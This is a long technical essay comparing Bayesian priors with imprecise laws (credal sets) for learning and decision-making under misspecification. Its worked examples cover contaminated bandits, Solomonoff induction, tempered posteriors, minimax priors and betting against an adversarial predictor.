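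Stronger forms of contamination are harder to fit into an imprecise law. Suppose a lever's chance of paying is 0.5 without contamination, and an adversary looks at 1,000 pulls and makes 100 that it chooses pay nothing. Only 10% of the data have changed, but the chance of a payment in those rounds is 0, below the law's minimum of 0.45.

Chen, Koehler and colleagues show how much it can matter which rounds are corrupted. In their example, the clean response is zero in 90% of rounds and either R or −R in the other 10%, with the same sign every time. An adversary who corrupts the informative 10% can make the two cases indistinguishable. If the same fraction of rounds is corrupted at random, about nine in ten informative responses survive. One can still express the adversary who chooses the rounds as a credal set by treating the whole sample as a single outcome, since the distributions over samples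 that this adversary can produce form a convex set. But the game then has only one round, so regret bounds for long games don't help.

The larger obstacle is that the two problems have different targets. In the theory of laws, the reward is a known function of the action and the observed outcome, but the clean reward is not such a function, because the same observations can come from different clean distributions. A regret bound against contaminated laws therefore does not fully solve the statistician's problem, though it gives a partial solution if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

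Let v be the clean expected reward of the best lever, and let the learner's regret be at most R. Since the contaminated law has a maximin value of at least (1 − ε)v, the learner earns at least (1 − ε)vT − R. At most εT of this can come from the contamination. The remainder is 1 − ε times the clean reward of the levers it pulled, so

clean regret ≤ (R + εT)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1 and R growing more slowly than T, the average clean regret is eventually at most about 0.111 per round. The two indistinguishable levers showed that no learner can guarantee less than 0.056. For bounded rewards, a learner of laws thus comes within a factor of two of the best possible clean guarantee, without trying to estimate anything clean. (Obtaining a small R may be difficult when there are many actions, because a Huber neighbourhood constrains probabilities by inequalities.)

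The connection no longer holds when rewards are unbounded. If a corrupted reward can be any negative number, every action has a lower expectation of minus infinity, so the contaminated laws give no reason to prefer one action to another. A robust statistician can still use medians to estimate the clean means of normally distributed rewards, and choose an action from those estimates.

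## Bayesian priors that are only approximately right

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are ordinary probability distributions may still hope that a nearly correct prior is good enough. "Nearly correct" can mean several things:

- The prior gives the true environment a small positive weight.
- The prior gives weight to a hypothesis that is close to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how much worse its forecasts are.
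- The hypotheses share only some features with the truth, such as the behaviour of every even bit.

Either of the first two kinds of prior leads to good forecasts of whatever the learner observes. If the hypotheses share only some features with the truth, the learner may fail to learn even those features.

### A small weight on the truth

Let μ be the true distribution over sequences of observations. A Bayesian with hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … gives a sequence x the probability

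ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

If μ is one of the hypotheses and has positive weight w, then ξ gives every event at least w times its true probability, so every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough for *merging of opinions*, which means that, with probability one, the total variation distance between the conditional distributions of ξ and μ over the entire future, given the past, tends to zero.

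QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof that tracks the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as the data x accumulate. If μ has positive weight w, this ratio can never exceed 1/w. Under the Bayesian's beliefs, its expected next value always equals its current value, so the bounded ratio must converge. Once it has nearly stopped changing, μ and ξ must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

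The theorem doesn't cover the most familiar example, a coin of unknown bias with a smooth prior over all biases. Such a prior gives each exact bias probability zero. If the bias is 0.65, the share of heads will certainly tend to 0.65, but the Bayesian always gives this event probability zero. The Bayesian's forecasts for the next toss still converge to the true bias. In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic who starts with a forecast of 0.11 for heads and an optimist who starts with 0.89 both approach 0.65. After 600 tosses, though, their opinions about the whole future still differ by 0.23 in total variation.

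A prior could give weight to every computable distribution, but no computer could then calculate its forecasts. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So any Bayesian predictor that a computer can run has a prior that gives no weight to some computable environment.

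### A hypothesis close to the truth

The *log loss* of a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a forecast of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a whole sequence x, the Bayesian's total is −ln ξ(x). Now take any hypothesis ν with weight w, true or false. Since ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x),

−ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w) − ln ν(x).

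As Sterkenburg stresses, this holds on every sequence, wherever the sequence comes from. Adding ln μ(x) to both sides and taking expectations under the truth μ gives

E[ln(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w) + KL(μ‖ν),

where KL(μ‖ν) = E[ln(μ(x)/ν(x))] is the relative entropy over the whole sequence. The left side is the Bayesian's expected excess loss over someone who knows the truth. The true distribution itself needs no weight at all.

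Suppose ν has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and its relative entropy from the truth is 0.01 nats per step. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 13.9 + 100 = 113.9 nats, or 0.0114 per step. The weight contributes a fixed 13.9 nats, and the error of ν contributes more than that after about 1,390 steps. Treating a coin with a 0.57 chance of heads as fair gives an error of about 0.01 nats per step. For binary outcomes the sum of the squared forecast errors is at most half the bound, so the Bayesian's root-mean-square error here is no more than about 0.075.

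Closeness in relative entropy is a stricter condition than closeness in total variation. If ν assigns probability zero to an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 rounds, ν and the true distribution may be only 0.001 apart in total variation, but the relative entropy is infinite. The first such outcome permanently reduces the posterior weight of ν to zero. Huber's contamination model allows such outcomes. A Bayesian can guard against them by mixing a fraction ε of the uniform distribution into each forecast. If the truth is ν contaminated by the same fraction, and there are k possible outcomes, the relative entropy is at most ε · ln k per step. For ε = 0.001 and ten outcomes, that is 0.0023 nats.

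### Good forecasts and bad decisions

The bound covers only what the learner observes, which depends on its actions. Suppose the left lever pays with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.9, but ν assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. A learner that trusts ν always pulls the left lever. Every forecast it tests is exactly right, so the relative entropy is zero, yet the learner forever earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would by pulling the right lever.

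Giving the truth a small prior weight may not help. Suppose that weight is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The expected gain from trying the right lever is then at most 3,000 times one in a million, or 0.003, while a single test pull loses about 0.5, so a learner that maximises expected reward will never test the lever.

Log loss also treats all rounds alike. A bound of 100 nats allows about 20 rounds in which ν gave a probability of only 0.01 to what happened. If ν gave a 99% probability that the ice would hold in those rounds, and it broke each time, its average log loss over 10,000 rounds is still excellent. A regret bound against a true law avoids both problems, because it counts rewards directly and the law constrains every action.

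### Competing with a class that lacks the truth

Daniil Ryabko compared two tasks in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*. In the realizable task, some member of a class generates the data, and the predictor has to succeed whichever member it is. In the nonrealizable task, anything may generate the data, and the predictor has to do well whenever some member of the class predicts well.

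If success means merging in total variation, a predictor that solves one task also solves the other. Merging requires the predictor to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the truth. This condition is transitive, so if the predictor meets it for ν and ν meets it for the truth, the predictor also meets it for the truth.

If success means that the average relative entropy per step tends to zero, a predictor that learns every ν in a class may still fail on a process that some ν in the class forecasts well. Its guarantee for ν covers only data typical of ν, and the true process may produce other data. For a countable class, a Bayesian mixture succeeds on these processes too, because its log-loss bound holds on every sequence. But many natural classes are too large for a countable mixture to cover in this way, including the class of stationary processes,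 whose statistics do not change over time. A predictor exists that learns every stationary process, but Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) proved in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible* that no single predictor succeeds on every process that some stationary predictor forecasts well. For processes with finite memory, both tasks have solutions.

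### Where a misspecified posterior goes

Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution that the prior excludes. With each draw, the log odds between two hypotheses change, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies from the truth, so the odds come to favour the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support that minimise relative entropy.

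There may be several such points, and Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior then need not converge. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The Bayesian then favours one of two equally wrong hypotheses at odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and will eventually become just as sure of the other.

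When the data are not independent draws, the posterior can mislead in other ways. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies Laplace's rule, which assumes a fixed bias, to two deterministic sequences. In the first, heads and tails alternate, and the forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the class. The second is the earlier sequence of blocks that double in length, now alternating between all heads and all tails. At the end of each block, the rule gives a probability of nearly 2/3 to the outcome that won't occur in the next block, and it still favours that outcome for the first third of that block.

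How much harm this does depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who makes a single guess for the whole of the next block at the end of each block will always be wrong. But guessing the more likely outcome before every toss is right about two thirds of the time, counted at the ends of blocks. On the supposedly harmless alternating sequence, this strategy is right at most half the time. In log loss, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the best fixed bias on both sequences, with about 0.64 nats per toss on the blocks and 0.69 on the alternating sequence.

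Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a more surprising failure in ordinary linear regression. Their model assumed that the noise had the same size everywhere, but in their data it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables, although a simple model gave the best predictions.

This happens because a mixture of false models can be closer to the truth than any one of them. Averaging several complicated curves gives a forecast that is narrow where the curves agree and wide where they disagree. This imitates noise of varying size, which no single model in the class can do. The mixture therefore has a good log loss while its estimates of the mean get worse. This does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's result, because standard consistency theorems for misspecified models do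 not apply to this regression model.

### A prior that is right about half the bits

The sequence of even and odd bits shows what can happen when a hypothesis shares only some features with the truth. Each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else. The odd bits follow no rule that the learner can express, and half of them are 1s. The learner has two hypotheses with equal weights. Hypothesis A gives every bit a 0.9 chance of being 0, which is exactly right for the even bits. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The table gives the average log loss in nats.

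| Hypothesis | Even bit | Odd bit | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every bit is 0 with chance 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 1.529 |
| B: every bit is fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

A gains 0.368 nats on each even bit but loses 0.511 on each odd bit, so it falls behind by 0.143 per pair. After 1,000 pairs the odds against A are around e¹⁴³ to 1. The learner concludes that the even bits are fair and grows more certain of this with more data. Kosoy warns in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan, that a Bayesian can fail to learn the even bits if no hypothesis fits the odd bits.

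A prior that treats the even and odd bits independently fixes this case. It has four hypotheses, one for each combination of "0.9" or "fair" on the even bits with "0.9" or "fair" on the odd bits, and each has a weight of 1/4. The probability of the data is then the product of an even-bit factor and an odd-bit factor, so the odd-bit factor cancels when the learner compares the two claims about the even bits. The correct claim gains 0.368 nats per pair, or 368 after 1,000 pairs, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits.

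However, this repair fails if we add a fifth hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly and with certainty but treats the even bits as fair coin flips. Its loss is 0.693 per pair, while the best of the four product hypotheses loses 0.325 + 0.693 = 1.018. The learner therefore favors the fifth hypothesis and again forecasts 0.5 for the even bits. So adding a hypothesis that improves the forecasts overall can ruin them on the bits the learner already predicted well. To prevent this, the class would also need a corrected copy of the fifth hypothesis, with the same predictions for the odd bits but a chance of 0.9 on the even ones. In general, for each hypothesis in the class, the class should also contain the versions obtained by correcting that hypothesis with any rule the learner ought to be able to learn.

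### Selected bits and the universal prior

The class of all computable hypotheses nearly has this property, which raises the question of whether Solomonoff induction learns partial rules. The earlier result about repeated even bits, which requires rescaled probabilities, is a special case of a theorem by Lattimore and colleagues about deterministic rules. The theorem covers any computable rule that looks at the past and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the predictor's probability for the bits the rule predicts tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

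The proof concerns the programs whose output breaks the rule. Since the rule is computable, one can detect the first break and cut the output there. These programs then behave like programs that print a finite string and stop. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of programs that stop at the current point becomes negligible compared with the weight of those that can go on. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that this last step rests on a result known only from a private communication. Their own proof uses a game between two players instead, and also gives the first rates of convergence.

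The rates are much worse than for a sequence that is computable as a whole. If a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues hoped for a similar bound on selected bits, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules the sum of the errors has no bound. The sum of the squared errors has a bound of order k⁴ · 2²ᵏ. For classifying inputs with a rule that runs within a fixed time limit, they improve this to k³, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 20, ignoring constants, the general bound is about 10¹⁷ and the classification bound is a few million. They don't know whether the general bound has to be exponential.

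A noisy rule, such as "each even bit is 0 with chance 0.9", is harder because no single bit violates it, so there is no point at which to cut the output. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks about a simple instance, in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an adversary with uncomputable methods picks the even ones. The question is whether the forecast for the odd bits converges to 1/2.

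Kusum proved that it does for a variant of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses can query a reflective oracle. The proof compares the predictor ξ with a corrected copy ν, which makes the same forecasts except that it moves any forecast outside the interval allowed by the rule to the nearest point inside. Hypotheses in the reflective setting can use the predictor's own forecasts, so ν belongs to the class. The total log loss of ξ therefore exceeds that of ν by at most a constant. Since both make the same forecasts on bits that the rule doesn't constrain, the whole excess comes from the bits that it does.

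The expected sum of squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted intervals is then at most (K + C) · ln(2)/2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses its interval by more than 0.1 would be at most 3,466. The bound holds for every rule that consists of computable bounds on the next bit's probability, so a Bayesian mixture can learn true laws of this form. The noisy case remains open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. Its forecasts are not computable, so the corrected copy may fall outside its class.

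Kusum's predictor is *calibrated* on every sequence, even when no informative rule is true. For example, suppose it makes infinitely many forecasts well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.7. Then the frequency of 1s in the rounds with forecasts in that range, with less weight on forecasts near its ends, comes arbitrarily close to the range. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A constant forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated on a sequence that alternates between heads and tails.

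### Repairing the prior or the update

Statisticians have developed several repairs for finite models, which may not contain corrected copies of their wrong hypotheses. Jewson (2026) reviews these repairs in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* and notes that wrong prior weights do less harm than wrong hypotheses, because data gradually override the weights but cannot make a false hypothesis true.

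James Berger's robust Bayesian analysis mainly addresses the weights. One version replaces the prior π with all the contaminated priors (1 − ε)π + εq, where q is arbitrary, and reports the range of resulting conclusions. For hypotheses A and B with ε = 0.1, the initial weight of A ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, which changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.22. This makes no difference against evidence of e¹⁴³, and all the priors lead to the same wrong forecast for the even bits. An analyst could contaminate the hypotheses instead of the weights, but Jewson reports that formal analyses of this kind are rare.

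*Tempered posteriors* raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1. One justification, which Jewson takes from Bissiri and colleagues, is that the ordinary posterior minimises the sum of the expected log loss on the data and the relative entropy from the prior. This description makes sense even if every hypothesis is false, and η sets the balance between the two terms. If a clerk records each of 1,000 coin tosses twice, a Bayesian who treats the records as 2,000 independent tosses gets an interval for the bias that is too narrow by a factor of √2, and η = 1/2 corrects it exactly. With several parameters, a single η generally can't correct all the intervals.

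Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method learns η from the data. It scores each value by the average loss of single hypotheses drawn from the posterior, rather than the loss of their mixture, so a mixture of bad models doesn't score better for resembling the noise. The method gave encouraging results on their regression data. But tempering doesn't solve the even-bits example, because with η = 0.1 hypothesis A still falls behind, only ten times more slowly.

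Miller and Dunson's *coarsened posterior* conditions on the event that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than identical to it. In practice this amounts to a tempered posterior with η = α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations, so the data never count for more than α observations. If α is 10 pairs of bits, the odds against A level off at about 4 to 1 and the forecast that an even bit will be 0 settles near 0.58, so the learner avoids false certainty but doesn't learn the rule.

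Another repair replaces log loss with a loss that counts only what matters, which gives a *Gibbs posterior*. If the loss counts only the even bits, the odd bits no longer interfere, and A beats B by 0.368 nats per pair. But someone has to decide beforehand which bits count, and the scale of the new loss is arbitrary, so the width of the posterior needs separate calibration. Agnoletto and colleagues (2025), whose work Jewson covers, specify only the mean and variance of the outcomes and leave the rest of the distribution open, as an imprecise law might. In linear regression this again leads to a tempered posterior.

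Unlike these methods, Thompson sampling chooses actions. In each round, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies it for bandits. Suppose the environment is drawn from one prior and the learner uses another, at a total variation distance of ε. Over H rounds, using the wrong prior reduces the learner's reward by at most order H²ε, up to logarithmic factors. A rough argument, comparing this learner with one that uses the right prior, gives the same order. In each round, the two posteriors lead to different actions with probability at most about 2ε, so the learners' actions differ at some point with probability at most about 2Hε, and the loss after that is at most H.

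With 100 rounds and ε = 0.001, this rough bound is 20 out of a possible 100. With 1,000 rounds it is 2,000, which is more than the learner could possibly lose. The result also covers only errors in the weights the prior gives to hypotheses, not errors in the hypotheses themselves. If the prior excludes every environment that could be drawn, ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if each of those environments differs from one of the learner's hypotheses by only a millionth in one lever's chance of giving a reward.

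## Whether a prior over adversaries gives the same guarantee

A Bayesian may object that someone who plans against an adversary is merely uncertain about what the adversary will do, and that uncertainty calls for a prior. The objection runs as follows:

1. Every maximin policy is also the best policy under some prior over the environments that the law allows.
2. A learner that follows a maximin policy therefore behaves as some Bayesian would.
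3. So credal sets achieve nothing that a suitable prior could not achieve.

The opening claim is a theorem under broad conditions, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

### The minimax theorem

Let π be a policy, possibly one that tosses coins, and let P be a distribution over the environments that a law allows. The *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which

max over π, min over P of E[reward] = min over P, max over π of E[reward].

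On the left, the learner commits to a policy and the adversary responds, while on the right the adversary commits to a distribution and the learner responds. Let V be the common value, π\* a policy that attains it on the left, and P\* a distribution that attains it on the right. Then π\* earns at least V against every choice the adversary can make, including P\*, and no policy earns more than V against P\*, so π\* is a best response to P\*. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) uses this property to define a *least favourable prior* as one under which a minimax policy is optimal.

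*Minimax forecasting*, a post about learning with incomplete models, proves that any minimax policy for a convex set of environments is optimal for some environment in the set. It also proves that if the prior gives positive weight to a true incomplete model, such a policy eventually earns at least what that model guarantees.

The theorem has limits, since a least favourable prior need not exist (Delatte, 2024). *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* proves that one always exists if losses are bounded below, but only by allowing finitely additive priors. These include a uniform distribution over the natural numbers, which gives each number probability zero.

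Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove a version of the theorem for regret in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*. When the adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve equals the regret of a Bayesian who knows the prior, when that prior is the worst possible. With k levers and n rounds, this regret is at most √(2kn), which is about 447 for 10 levers and 10,000 rounds. Some policy must therefore stay within about that bound against every such adversary. But the proof does not construct the policy, and a Bayesian who picks a prior has no reason to end up with it.

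### Guessing bits that may be anything

Suppose the law allows everything, and the learner guesses one bit in each of 1,000 rounds, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A learner that guesses by tossing a fair coin, which the adversary cannot foresee, has an expected total reward of 500 whatever the bits are. No policy can guarantee a higher expected reward because, as Rakhlin and Li (2015) point out in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, no method correctly predicts more than half of a completely random sequence on average.

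Fair independent bits are thus a least favourable prior. But under this prior every policy has an expected score of exactly 500, so every policy is optimal, even always guessing 0. That policy scores 0 on a sequence of 1,000 ones, so a policy can be optimal for the least favourable prior and still lack the guarantee.

The prior also doesn't distinguish better policies from worse ones. *The Blackwell Prediction for 0-1 Sequences and a Generalization* (Lerche, 2013) describes a randomised method by David Blackwell that does well on every sequence. If the share of 1s settles at x, the method's long-run share of correct guesses is at least the larger of x and 1 − x. On the run of ones it is right almost every time, while coin tossing is right half the time. A Bayesian who is certain that the bits are fair has no reason to prefer Blackwell's method to either of the others.

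Such ties are common because a randomised policy's expected reward is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can be optimal under a prior only if each of them is optimal too. So when a guarantee depends on randomising, even a Bayesian for whom the policy with the guarantee is optimal is indifferent between it and the deterministic policies it mixes, which may lack the guarantee. In the guessing game, every deterministic policy lacks it, since for each one some sequence makes every guess wrong.

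Two agents that choose the same actions with the same probabilities after every history earn the same expected reward in every environment, whatever they believe. A Bayesian who happens to break ties by tossing a coin therefore has the full guarantee. But the prior gives no reason to prefer the coin to another way of breaking ties. The reason to choose it is its worst-case performance.

The prior does lead to the guarantee when the learner announces a probability for each bit and is scored by log loss. Under fair independent bits, the optimal forecast is 0.5 every time, and no other forecast ties with it. Its loss is 0.69 nats per bit on every sequence. This fits a theorem in UW-Madison's *Stat 710 Lecture 3* (2019). A policy that is optimal for a prior and has the same expected loss in every environment is minimax, and if it is the only optimal policy for that prior, it is the only minimax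 policy.

### Unforeseen histories and changing priors

A least favourable prior may also give probability zero to histories that the law allows. Suppose a slot machine has a lamp. When the lamp is dark, both levers pay 0.5. When it is lit, the left lever pays 0.9 and the right lever pays nothing. The law does not restrict when the lamp is lit, so the maximin value is 0.5 and the least favourable prior puts probability one on the lamp always being dark. Under that prior, a policy that pulls the right lever whenever the lamp is lit is optimal, because the Bayesian is certain that the lamp will never be lit. If the lamp is always lit, the policy earns nothing. A tiny prior weight on the lamp being lit would fix this, though it would not remove the ties in the guessing game.

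Another difficulty is that the least favourable prior depends on the rewards. The essay *Knightian uncertainty*, which defends Bayesian decision-making, discusses a man who believes only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. He will not pay $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, because its expected payment could be as low as $0.44. For the same reason, he refuses a ticket at that price that pays $1.10 on tails, but he gladly buys both together, because the pair costs $1 and always pays $1.10. A Bayesian who cares only about expected money would refuse the first ticket only if his probability of heads were below 0.455, and the second only if it were above 0.545, so no single probability would lead him to refuse both.

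The essay responds with the example of a Bayesian called Paranoid Perry, who believes that nature chooses the coin's bias after seeing which bet he takes. Perry makes the same choices as the man with the interval. In effect, he uses 0.4 for one ticket and 0.6 for the other, so his probability of heads depends on which ticket he is offered.

A similar effect appears when estimating a coin's bias. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University derive the minimax estimate for squared error after n tosses. It equals the share of heads after adding √n imaginary tosses, half of them heads, and it corresponds to a prior that favours biases near 0.5. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the estimate is 75/110, or about 0.68. Someone who plans 10,000 tosses has to add 100 imaginary tosses instead of 10, and so must start with a firmer belief that the coin is nearly fair. The prior also depends on how errors are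 penalised. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) shows that if the penalty is larger for biases near 0 and 1, in a particular proportion, the plain share of heads becomes minimax and the corresponding prior is uniform. These priors are useful for calculation, but it would be odd to call them beliefs about the coin.

Being minimax for every horizon separately may not even be desirable. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) considers all binary sequences that consist only of zeros from some point on. At any fixed horizon the bits so far could be anything, so the minimax strategy is to forecast 0.5 every round, which incurs one bit of log loss each time. There are only countably many such sequences, so a Bayesian can give each a positive prior weight, which keeps the total loss on each sequence bounded.

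### Averaging over a credal set

A more direct way to replace a credal set with a prior is to average over its members. When Filan asked what this would lose, Kosoy raised the technical problem that it is unclear what averaging over a convex set means in infinitely many dimensions. Kosoy's more important objection was that any average is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, whose guarantees generally require the truth to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, whereas a credal set only needs to contain the environment.

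In Filan's example, a learner that is ignorant about the odd bits models them as fair coin tosses, when in fact a third of them are 1s. A rival hypothesis that fits the odd bits better can then gain nearly all the posterior weight even if it is wrong about the even bits, as in the earlier example of a prior that is right about half the bits.

But a carefully chosen prior can do more for forecasts than Kosoy's answer implies. Ryabko considers any set of distributions over sequences, such as all those that satisfy some law, and any predictor. There is always a Bayesian mixture of countably many members of the set that does nearly as well as the predictor on *every* member. Over n steps, the mixture's expected log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus smaller terms. For n = 10,000, the main term is 106 bits, or about 0.011 per step.

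For instance, let the set contain every individual sequence in which the share of 1s tends to 1/3. A constant forecast of 1/3 has a log loss of 0.918 bits per step, and no predictor has a better worst case. A mixture of countably many of these sequences achieves the same rate on every sequence in the set, even though its prior leaves out almost all of them, because the sequences it includes agree with the others for long enough. So a prior can give the same log-loss guarantee as a law, but it has to be built for this purpose. The theorem does not cover learners whose actions affect what they observe.

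Ryabko also shows that a Bayesian mixture can predict worse than the best hypothesis in its set if the truth lies outside the set. In his counterexample, each hypothesis belongs to one sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s is about p. As long as the data follow that sequence, the hypothesis gives the next bit a chance p of being 1. After any deviation, it predicts the symbol 2 forever. If the data are one of these sequences, the matching hypothesis predicts as well as a coin with bias p. A mixture loses twice as much per step, about 0.94 bits instead of 0.47 when p = 0.1, because it also has to identify the sequence. Every prior over this set leads to this extra loss, which a predictor that always uses the coin avoids.

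Ryabko concludes that a model should be large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if this makes some loss unavoidable, and that arbitrary sequences can represent whatever is completely unknown. This is close to partial realizability, although Ryabko's predictors are Bayesian.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue against Bayesianism. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of true answers are equally likely. An agent called Omega asks a player one of the questions. The player can answer yes or no, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or can decline to bet.

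Bob is a Bayesian who believes that his answers influence neither the truth nor Omega's choice of question. He considers each answer equally likely to be right, so he expects to gain 0.55 − 0.50 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows the true answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right on both with probability 1/4. Otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so his actual expected payoff is

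(1/4) · 1.10 − (3/4) · 1 = −$0.475.

Bob cannot avoid this by adjusting his probabilities. Under any joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least 1/2 once he hears the question. Betting on the more likely answer then seems to be worth at least $0.05.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the credal set of all joint distributions in which the four combinations of true answers are equally likely. For any pair of answers she might give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega always asks a question she gets wrong, if there is one. Betting therefore has a lower expectation of −$0.475, so she declines, which is worth $0.

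Her choice is best only if Omega can also foresee any coin she tosses. With a private coin, Ingrid would be right half the time whichever question Omega asks, which guarantees $0.05. The example then has the same structure as the guessing game. Under the least favourable prior, Omega picks a question at random and every answer is worth $0.05, including the fixed answers that Omega can exploit.

A private coin also weakens an objection in *Knightian uncertainty*. One of two tennis players wins 99% of their matches, but Perry does not know which. A bookie offers him two-to-one odds on the player of his choice, and he declines because he is sure that whichever player he picks will be the weaker one. The essay presents this as absurd, but a maximin agent with a private coin would let it pick the player and expect to gain $0.50 per dollar staked.

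If Omega can foresee coin flips, declining is right, and Bob can reach the same decision by dropping the assumption that Omega's choice is independent of his answers. He would be correct to drop it, because Omega's choice does depend on his predicted answers, although *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes this as postulating an odd causal structure. Bob needs only a mild suspicion to decline. If he gives probability p to Omega exploiting him and otherwise expects a random question, betting is worth 0.05 − 0.525p, which is negative once p exceeds about 9.5%. *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (Kadane, 1992) likewise uses distrust to explain why people in experiments avoid bets with unknown odds.

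Bob can also learn. If the game repeats with fresh questions and he starts out assigning a 1% probability to Omega exploiting him, each loss multiplies the odds of exploitation by 1.5 and each win halves them. He will stop betting after about 20 rounds, having lost roughly $9. A follow-up essay, also titled *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that this is the right kind of caution, because Bayesians become defensive when the environment works against them, while maximin agents stay defensive however favorable it is. The claim about maximin agents is true of one with a single law, such as Ingrid, but a learner whose class also contains the stricter law that Omega chooses questions at random would try betting too.

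The difference appears when Omega does something Bob did not foresee. Suppose Omega asks at random for 10,000 rounds and then begins to exploit him. By then Bob has won about $500, and his odds that Omega is an exploiter have fallen by a factor of about e¹⁴³⁸. He needs about 11,000 more rounds to become suspicious enough to stop, and loses about $5,200 during them.

A much cruder learner avoids this. Over 21,000 rounds, it bets every time until its net loss reaches $145, roughly the square root of the number of rounds, and then declines for good. It can never lose more than $146, whatever Omega does. If Omega asks at random throughout, the chance that the learner ever stops is about two in a million, so it collects nearly the full $0.05 per round. It therefore has low regret against both the law that allows Omega any choice and the law that makes the choice random.

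Bob could protect himself from this trick by adding hypotheses in which Omega changes its behaviour at some point. But Omega might then alternate between random and hostile phases, or exploit him only on certain topics, and Bob would need more hypotheses for those. The crude learner's limit on losses holds in all these cases without a hypothesis about how Omega chooses.

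## When the law itself is only approximately true

The regret bounds for laws require some informative law in the class to hold exactly, and Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their class still contains a true hypothesis. A critic can object that this assumes realizability again, for laws instead of models. Anyone who doubts that a learner's class contains a perfect model may equally doubt that it contains a perfect law.

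The objection is right about the logical form, since regret as Appel and Kosoy define it covers only environments that satisfy the law. If the environment breaks every informative law, the learner has only the trivial law's guarantee, which is zero in the two-lever example.

Still, an inexact law is easier to correct than an inexact model. Weakening the law can make it true, and the weaker law is often about as short as the original. A model becomes true only when someone adds the missing detail, which may be too much for any learner to store. The objection therefore matters most where weakening a law has serious drawbacks or doesn't make it true.

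### One exception in a hundred

Suppose the game of bit pairs gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the second bit and nothing for guesses of the first. Under the even-bits law, repeating the first bit always earns 1 per round. If the second bit differs from the first in 1% of rounds, the law is false, and if these exceptions are independent, there is an even chance that one occurs within the first 69 rounds. A learner whose class contains only this law and the trivial one then has no useful guarantee. It could guess the opposite of the first bit for the rest of the game without regret against any true law, although repeating the first bit would be right 99% of the time.

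If the exceptions are independent, a looser law solves the problem. "The chance of an unequal pair is at most 0.05" is true in every round and guarantees 0.95 per round, or 9,500 over 10,000 rounds. A limit of 0.01 is also true and guarantees 9,900. A class can contain many such limits, and a learner with low regret against all of them benefits from the lowest true one.

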